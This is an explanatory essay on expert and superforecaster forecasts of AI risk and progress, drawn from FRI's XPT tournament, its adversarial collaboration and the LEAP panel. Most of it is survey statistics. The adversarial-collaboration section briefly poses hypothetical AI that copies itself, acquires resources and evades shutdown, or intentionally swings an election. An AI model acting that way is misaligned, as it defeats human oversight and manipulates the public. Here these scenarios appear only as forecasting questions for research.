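Ezra Karger, a research director at FRI, describes the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to deal with each other's arguments. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants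 explained their forecasts in writing throughout, producing more than five million words.

Everyone answered the questions on existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer-term or narrower matters, such as the cost of the largest AI training run. FRI set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what others will say. It also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and Tetlock had argued for rewarding explanations as well as accuracy.

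### What the groups believed in 2022

The XPT counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, the threshold that LEAP later used. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify, since even the deaths from the Black Death were spread over decades. The XPT counted humanity as extinct if the world's population fell below 5,000, so an extinction question could resolve Yes even if a few small groups of people survived.

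These are the median estimates for 2100 at the end of the tournament, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The any-cause figures cover all the experts, and the figures for each specific risk cover only experts on that risk.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
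| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. For earlier dates, Hadshar gives medians that are much further apart, with the experts' about 37 times the superforecasters' for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and 200 times for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%). Nobody knows how well people can tell a chance of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in a million, so the 2030 ratio deserves little weight. Still, the larger ratios for earlier dates suggest that the groups disagreed about how soon AI might become dangerous at least as much as about whether it ever would.

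### How far people moved

The AI experts began the debate with a 6% forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 and ended at 3%. The superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts, from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Even the experts' change may have had little to do with persuasion. It is statistically significant only if each forecast is treated as independent, but the forecasters had spent months talking to one another. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the dropout was a big problem for measuring changes of belief, though he thinks it did little harm to the overall estimates.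 On the shorter-range questions, too few people gave a forecast at the start for FRI to measure convergence.

### Evidence and base rates

FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference in their median forecasts for the next few years. If the AI experts had known important facts that the superforecasters didn't, the groups should have disagreed about the near future of AI too. The experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060, a modest gap compared with the eightfold difference in their risk estimates. They differed much more about what AI would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that global output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

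After the tournament, FRI surveyed participants to test how much the expected date of powerful AI mattered. It asked them to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour, or transform the economy as much as if it could. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen once such AI existed.

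Base rates may better explain the disagreement. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same chance of extinction from natural causes, which have a long record, and they also agreed on how much the world would warm. This counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every small risk. The groups disagreed about events without a precedent, where each forecaster had to decide what to compare AI with. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, met many teammates who compared it with earlier waves of AI hype, or with the internet, which had done less for economic growth than people predicted.

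People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give them for biological threats and nuclear war. They may have had a general sense that the world is fragile, which has little to do with AI. Or they may have expected AI to help people make weapons, which would also raise all three estimates. The XPT data can't show which explanation is right.

### Recruitment, incentives and effort

FRI recruited experts partly by asking its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI, so recruiting this way probably raised the experts' estimates, though nobody has shown by how much. Karger points out that the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and that three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the risks too small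 to be interesting. He also notes that the experts' figures resemble those in other surveys. Recruitment could explain why the groups started far apart, but it is a weaker explanation for why discussion did so little to bring their estimates together.

Weak incentives might be a better explanation there, because nobody can collect a prize after extinction. Alexander dismisses it because people who said 3% and people who said 0.4% will look about equally right if humanity survives to 2100, so neither group had anything to gain by skewing their answers. But by the same reasoning, neither group would be penalized for carelessness.

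In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when the result was less likely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, those most convinced of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They also overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, so the gap between near and distant forecasts is only weak evidence of bias.

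Many participants blamed the quality of the discussion. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting, often for more than a week, for responses from about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He had the most success with someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand causality, and who softened after McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some exchanges were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing".

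However, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. This evidence is inconclusive because the most active participants may also have been the most opinionated. A better test would give people with opposing views much more time on one topic.

### The adversarial collaboration

FRI ran such a test in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all with very low estimates in the XPT. For the worried group, FRI asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism to recommend good advocates. Neither group was meant to be representative.

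The participants worked for eight weeks, reading background material, debating online and joining video calls, some with outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe included unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Several people attributed their change to outside news, and with 11 people in each group, one or two can shift the median.

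*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* says each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and treats this as moderate evidence that poor engagement did not cause their disagreement. But one reader found that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's opening claim, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

#### What would change their minds

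The participants looked for "cruxes", near-term events that would shift their estimates for 2100, and FRI had them forecast about 40 of these. The most promising crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems) or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years of progress without one would reassure the worried group. FRI expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

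The effect is so small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding was unlikely. They gave it about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only slightly, to about 0.09%, if there is no such finding.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would respond most to a shift among AI safety researchers, and the sceptics to the XPT's superforecasters putting extinction from AI at 5% or more when asked again in 2030. Deferring to people one trusts can be reasonable, since they have probably seen evidence that changed their minds, but the two groups trusted different people and would respond much less if the other side changed its mind.

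Among outside events, the worried group would learn most from a year-long war between major powers, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics would learn most from an AI intentionally swinging a democratic election on its own, and from superforecasters judging in 2030 that technology able to wipe out humanity was very likely to exist by 2100. Neither group would learn much from near-term economic effects or many measures of AI capability, which are staples of surveys such as LEAP.

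The 5% figure applies to one event at a time. Several cruxes could resolve the same way and together change people's minds much more, but there were too many combinations for FRI to ask about. No one knows how well people can predict their own reactions to news, either. Most of the questions will resolve by 2030, when FRI can compare people's predicted reactions with their actual ones.

#### Timing and the burden of proof

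The two groups agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought it very likely that by then AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work (90% among sceptics, 88% among the worried). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being.

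The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics' 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, it would amount to about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. So they must have expected most of the danger to come after 2100, or to take forms much milder than extinction. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but hold back from using it widely, because of coordinated decisions or high costs, while the worried group gave this a 4% chance.

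These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Disagreements about each step of such an argument can multiply into a much larger disagreement about the result. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each step a 75% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up at 24%. Someone who gives each step 25% ends up at 0.1%, even though they don't consider any single step absurd. These results are close to the groups' opening estimates. The worried group claimed that survival requires many things to go right. On that view, the probabilities multiply to give the chance of survival instead of the chance of catastrophe.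 A person's estimate therefore depends heavily on which outcome they treat as the default.

In the comments on FRI's post, one reader defended the worried group by arguing that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, and that the explanation will have several steps. Another replied that a position shouldn't be held to a lower standard because it is hard to argue for, and that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That is fair as a general rule, but we can't use it to work out how much to discount this particular argument. FRI has suggested testing whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse than others, which would be more useful than further debate.

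### What to make of the failure to agree

These estimates may reflect people's worldviews more than evidence about AI. If two people are equally well informed and reason well, each should treat the other's estimate as evidence and move towards it. After reading the XPT results, Alexander reluctantly lowered his probability of AI-caused extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%. Most participants barely changed their estimates, presumably because they thought the other side's judgement was worse than their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so past accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the two sides.

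The estimates themselves may also be unreliable. In FRI's experiment with the odds of rare events, which sharply lowered the public's estimates, several people simply chose the lowest number on the list, even after FRI had removed the rarest examples. As of 2024, FRI had not run this experiment on experts or superforecasters.

The other reading is that finding out where people disagree is a result in itself. Disagreement is common even when scholars can settle a question by experiment. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of academics who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group felt they had learned when each theory holds. FRI's participants learned something comparable. In the two projects, the main reason for scepticism turned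 out to be neither doubt that AI would ever become powerful nor unfamiliarity with the arguments.

The first reading seems right that nobody should treat the estimates for 2100 as measurements of a hazard in the way that flood statistics are. But it goes too far if it implies that evidence can't bear on a worldview, because the sceptics named a test result that would raise their estimate tenfold, even if they didn't expect to see it.

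People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about the risk. When FRI asked XPT participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only in a question asked after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the threats.

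Karger advises policymakers to check whether a decision changes depending on which group's estimate they use. Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. It would remove 0.038 percentage points of risk by the superforecasters' estimate and 0.3 points by the experts'. A government willing to pay more than about $26 billion per percentage point should fund the programme whichever group is right, and one that would pay less than about $3 billion should reject it. Only a government whose limit is between those two amounts needs to decide which group to believe.

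## Following the same experts over time

A government choosing between two groups' estimates would also want to know whether either group is changing its mind. The XPT could not show this well, because half of its experts left before the end and the rest had only four months of news to react to. LEAP is a panel survey, in which FRI surveys the same people repeatedly for at least three years.

### New people or the same people

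Suppose half of all AI researchers think there is a 20% chance that AI will be running large companies by 2040, and the other half think there is a 60% chance. In 2025, a pollster gets replies from 60 doubters and 40 believers, so the average is 36%. In 2026, the believers are keener to reply, and the pollster hears from 40 doubters and 60 believers. The average rises to 44% even though no researcher has changed their mind, and a newspaper could report that researchers have grown more confident.

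If she had gone back to the first hundred people, the average would have been 36% both times. A panel can also reveal changes that cancel out. If 30 people raise their forecasts by 10 points and 30 others lower theirs by 10, the average stays the same, but the panel shows that 60 people changed their forecasts.

The AI Impacts surveys mostly had new respondents each time, a design statisticians call a repeated cross-section. Changes in who replied could therefore account for some of the changes in the forecast dates.

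Panels also measure change more precisely than separate samples do. If forecasts have a standard deviation of σ across people, two separate samples of n people give a standard error of σ√(2/n) for the change in the average. A panel of n people gives σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n), where ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. With 200 people, a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.8, the standard errors are 2 points for separate samples and 0.9 points for a panel. A rise of 3 points could easily be due to chance with separate samples, but not with a panel.

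Repeated cross-sections have the advantage of including newcomers. Someone who starts working on AI in 2027 can't belong to a panel that FRI recruited in 2025. Taking part in a panel may also change people, since a panellist who has answered sixty questions about AI has probably read more about its effects than her colleagues have. Organisers can check for both problems by adding some new recruits each year.

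### A LEAP survey, step by step

FRI calls each survey a wave. Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, and FRI tells experts to expect it to take 30 to 40 minutes. The first three waves covered general progress, science and adoption, and later ones covered robotics, the economy, security and AI research. FRI gets ideas for questions from academic papers, forecasting sites, public statements by AI leaders and the panellists themselves. In the first wave, respondents described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. FRI made a list from their answers and asked in the second wave which of those limitations the panel would still consider serious in 2030.

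One question from 2025 was about the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving vehicles would provide. A respondent reads the resolution criteria and the historical baseline, 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024. She enters her 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for 2027 and 2030, then explains her forecast in writing. She can edit her answers for a short time, and FRI uses the last version.

FRI then checks the answers. Murphy and colleagues moved impossible values to the nearest possible one and deleted forecasts with quantiles in the wrong order. These changes affected fewer than 1% of forecasts. The team also removed 2 experts and 35 members of the public who had averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per explanation.

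### Dropout and anchoring

Between the second and third waves, completions fell by 1.7% among economists and 7.2% among policy researchers. If those rates continued for ten more waves, 84% of the economists would remain but only 47% of the policy researchers. FRI gives each expert group a quarter of the weight, so the imbalance between groups wouldn't distort the average. But the remaining policy researchers would represent their whole group, and they might think differently from those who had left.

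FRI can avoid mistaking dropout for a change of opinion by comparing only people who answered both times. For the one question it has repeated so far, 264 experts and superforecasters had done so, about two-thirds of the 399 who answered at least one of the first three waves. The comparison can't show how the opinions of those who dropped out would have changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also collects forecasts from AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* is a dashboard on which a group of leading models updates its forecasts of catastrophic risk every week. Dropout isn't a problem there, but developers keep replacing their models. If FRI swaps an old model for a new one, the average may move because the group has changed, even if none of the remaining models has revised its forecast.

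Sarma and colleagues list anchoring, or staying too close to a number one already has in mind, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. A panellist who remembers answering 18% may change it to 20% instead of thinking the question through again. FRI also publishes each wave's results, so panellists can see the others' answers before a question is repeated, and some may move towards the median. But most panellists have probably forgotten their exact answers, since nine months and about forty other questions separate the two answers. FRI could measure anchoring by reminding a random half of the panel of their old answers.

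### What the panel expected in 2025

These are the median expert's forecasts for 2030 from the first three waves.

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| American work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| American electricity used to train and run AI | 1% | 7% |
| American ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles | 0.27% | 20% |
| American adults using AI for companionship daily | 6% | 15% |
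| Private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion | $260 billion |

For scale, 7% of American electricity is about one and a half times what all the country's data centres were using. Even the cautious experts expected a lot of growth. A quarter of the experts put the figure at 5% or less, but even 5% would be five times the starting value.

The public expected less progress than the experts, with median forecasts of 10% for work hours and 12% for self-driving trips. Across the 68 forecasts that FRI also used to compare its expert groups, the public predicted significantly less progress than the experts on 71% and more on 21%. One exception was drugs discovered with AI, where the public expected a larger share of sales in 2027 than experts did but a smaller share in 2040. Perhaps the public thought less about how long drug approval takes.

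Superforecasters were closer to the experts, and the two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts. But they differed widely on self-driving vehicles, where superforecasters forecast 8% and experts forecast 20%.

The experts were far more cautious than the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and in May that it could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In August, Elon Musk endorsed a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that the recent trend would give.

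Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that these statements can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecasts. Amodei said what "could" happen to unemployment, and "could" might mean a 10% chance. The leaders also disagree with each other. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AI with all of people's cognitive abilities might arrive in five to ten years, which is compatible with quite slow progress up to 2030. The gap is probably real, but measuring it would require the leaders to answer LEAP's questions.

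### General AI and its benefits

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its eighth survey wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", in every sector and by the standards of 2025, "on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform". The system also had to have "an inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor", where inference means running a trained model.

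The word "every" makes this demanding, because one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay AGI. But the system doesn't have to do any physical work, and it can cost several times as much as a person.

Panellists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and then the year they expected this agreement if it happened at all. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. Assuming it happened, the median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

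The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees at some point this century, so it doesn't mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. Someone who gave the median answers to both parts would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. That chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The panel might also take years to recognise AGI, or declare it too early, and its membership by then is hard to predict.

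In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for machines that beat people at every task, including physical ones, was 2047. LEAP's date for an apparently easier milestone is later, but the two surveys had different respondents and definitions, and only LEAP's definition required a vote. The later date therefore doesn't mean that experts have grown more doubtful.

The eighth wave also covered opinions about the next 20 years. Among experts, 58% expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive, compared with 70% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. About two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful personal relationships.

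LEAP's tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered the possible benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, to kill 1.65 million in 2050 under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress. They expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, they also expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in recent decades.

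The panellists expected almost no change in life satisfaction. The world average on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advances. Many panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had moved the average much.

### How expectations for 2040 changed

In its eighth wave, FRI repeated the question of how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. Respondents divided 100% probability among levels 5 to 10 of Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Someone who gives 30% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 has an expected level of 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.9. The table gives the average expected level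 among people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a level. Those shares suggest that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. With at least 200 matched experts, chance would typically move the average by about 0.06, so the rise of 0.20 is very probably not due to chance.

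Most of the movement was towards the middle of the scale. Among matched experts, the share who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters rose from level 7 to level 8. In the whole panel, including people who answered only once, experts' average probability of at least level 8 rose from 63% to 70%, while their average probability of at least level 9 rose only from 32% to 35%.

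Silver's scale is roughly logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so a change of 0.2 is larger than it sounds. If each level meant ten times the effect of the one below, 0.2 of a level would be an increase of almost 60%. Nobody can measure a technology's effect on society that precisely, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

### Did people change their minds enough?

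A forecaster who is sure she will say 70% next month should say 70% today. More generally, her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. There are two ways to check whether people's forecasts follow this rule.

#### Comparing the change with the earlier forecast

A more direct check is to compare each expert's change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule required, as Tetlock did with his hedgehogs and foxes. This works only if the organiser asked the experts in advance how likely the evidence would be under each view.

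A rougher check needs only the spread of the original forecast. Suppose an expert's forecast for 2040 has a standard deviation of one level, so its variance is 1. If she will know the answer in 2040, the squares of her revisions until then should add up to 1 on average. Nine months is about a twentieth of that period, so if news arrives evenly, her revision over nine months should typically be √0.05, or about 0.22 of a level.

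By this standard, the experts' average change of 0.20 looks reasonable, though a period with unusually big news would justify more. Individual changes look too large. About a quarter of participants moved by more than a whole level, but even if half of all the relevant news up to 2040 had arrived in those nine months, only about 16% should have moved that far. Many of them probably answered a vague question differently on different days. This noise mostly cancels out in an average, so LEAP's group results are more trustworthy than any one panellist's change.

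#### Looking for predictable changes

The other check is whether a person's earlier revisions predict her later ones. Someone who goes from 30% to 40%, then 50%, then 60% is reacting too slowly, because her next answer becomes predictable. Someone who repeatedly jumps, say from 30% to 60%, and then falls back to 45% is overreacting. Among people who react correctly, the correlation between one revision and the next should be about zero.

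Random errors in people's answers can hide slow reactions. Suppose nothing happens between three surveys and a person's answers differ only by random errors e₁, e₂ and e₃. Her revisions are e₂ − e₁ and e₃ − e₂. An unusually high second answer raises the first revision and lowers the second, so the two revisions have a correlation of −0.5. An organiser can avoid this by comparing the change between the first and second surveys with the change between the third and fourth, because those changes have no answer in common.

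FRI has asked the question about 2040 only twice, so it has one revision per person and nothing to compare it with. It will also need many different questions, because all the panellists read the same news and one surprising year could make 264 people look slow to update at the same time.

The check works for probabilities with a fixed deadline but not for median dates. Suppose a machine has a constant 10% chance of breaking down each year. The median time until it breaks is between six and seven years, however long it has already lasted. Each year without a breakdown moves the median date a year later, even if the forecast was sound. If the panel's median date for AGI moves from 2050 to 2052 by 2028, the shift alone won't show that experts were too optimistic in 2026.

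### What the written reasons add

Panellists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves, over 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. For each question, FRI compares the explanations from people with high and low forecasts and looks for where they differ. Human and AI judges also score the explanations for prizes. FRI keeps the criteria secret so that people can't write to please the judges.

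On self-driving vehicles, forecasters who gave high numbers often cited the growth of Waymo's robotaxi service, which one described as "more-than-doubling every year". Those who gave low numbers answered that engineers have to adapt the technology to each region, sometimes down to single intersections. If the share doubled every year from 0.27% at the end of 2024, it would reach 17% by the end of 2030, close to the experts' 20%. The superforecasters' 8% corresponds to about five doublings instead of six. Much of the gap between the two groups could therefore come from a difference of about a year in when they expect growth to slow.

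People can also give the same forecast for opposite reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters gave statistically indistinguishable forecasts for the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030. Yet some panellists attributed the building boom to a financial bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring companies much more revenue without more staff. A crash in technology shares would surprise the second group much more than the first, so the two groups should revise their forecasts differently.

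The explanations are limited evidence. A panellist may pick a number by instinct and find reasons afterwards, and the prizes may favour good writers over good forecasters. In its summaries, FRI also tends to report that "many" or "some" respondents made a point, without giving a count. If FRI recorded which arguments each person used, it could test whether people who relied on, say, growth trends were more accurate. With repeated questions, it could also check whether people who changed their forecasts cited new evidence.

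## How forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Nobody can properly judge a panellist's reasons until some of her questions have resolved. LEAP is new, so the oldest AI forecasts that FRI can check come from the XPT. By mid-2025, about three years after participants made their forecasts, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved.

### The XPT's first 38 results

Four of the resolved questions were about AI's performance on hard tests. Three covered MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

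| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Across all 38 questions, though, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

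Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters on AI, but there their forecasts were more accurate. If specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology, the AI experts' better results are weaker evidence that they understood AI better.

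Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the "no change" rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

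Forecasters had underestimated AI test scores before. In 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt started a series of contests to forecast scores on tests including MATH and MMLU. Sarma and colleagues report that the scores were much higher than forecasters had thought likely, and that superforecasters underestimated them the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also describes both groups as underestimating progress, but with the experts further off than the forecasters.

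### LEAP's forecasts of test scores

In summer 2025, FRI told LEAP's panel that the best AI had solved 19% of FrontierMath. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that the best score reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so models passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Only 23% of experts had given a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030.

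LEAP's question covers FrontierMath's three easier tiers and excludes Tier 4, whose problems can take specialists weeks. It specifies the problems as they stood in April 2025, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a new version released on 12 June 2026 fixed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers and removed another five.

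If each of those errors caused a correct solution to be marked wrong, a flawless system would have scored only 57% on the original set. The maximum score was probably higher, because some errors may not have affected the answer. Under LEAP's rules, FRI should try to have models tested on the original problems, so the official result for 2030 could conceivably fall below 75% even though models can solve nearly all the corrected ones. A low score for that reason would not be good evidence that the 2025 forecast was accurate.

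Another possible objection is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions it lacks. On Tier 4, where Epoch AI withholds some problems entirely, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI can see and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions, so there is little sign that OpenAI's access inflated the score.

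LEAP's panel made a similar mistake about programming. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

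GPT-5.2's 33% score means it solved five of only 15 problems. One reader pointed out that earlier models had solved one problem each but three different problems between them, which makes the jump to five less dramatic. The forecasting question was also about the highest score by any model, and the highest of many noisy scores is often inflated by luck. Still, forecasters knew they were predicting a maximum and should have allowed for that.

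### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's experts were also too cautious about research mathematics. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its AI agents that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this kind of result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey that he cites, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve such a problem around 2054.

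Forecasters on Metaculus also expected AI to take longer to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or people to solve one first. In late 2025, 230 of them gave a 38% chance of "yes" on isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* The median date was December 2035 on a stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

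#### The proof and the official answer

LEAP's question may not resolve Yes for 2027. Its criteria require credible reports from the Clay institute that someone has found a solution. The institute awards a prize only after a qualifying outlet has published the proof, two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted the proof. The award for the only problem solved before came more than seven years after publication. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could also take several years. The institute could acknowledge a solution before awarding the prize, and FRI would then have to decide whether that meets the criteria.

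In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with FRI on LEAP, explains how he used these rules. He gave 2% for 2027 because he thought the two-year wait nearly ruled it out, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves No, his 2% will get a Brier score of 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% will get 0.01, both excellent. Readers won't be able to tell from either score whether the forecaster expected an AI to find a proof in 2026.

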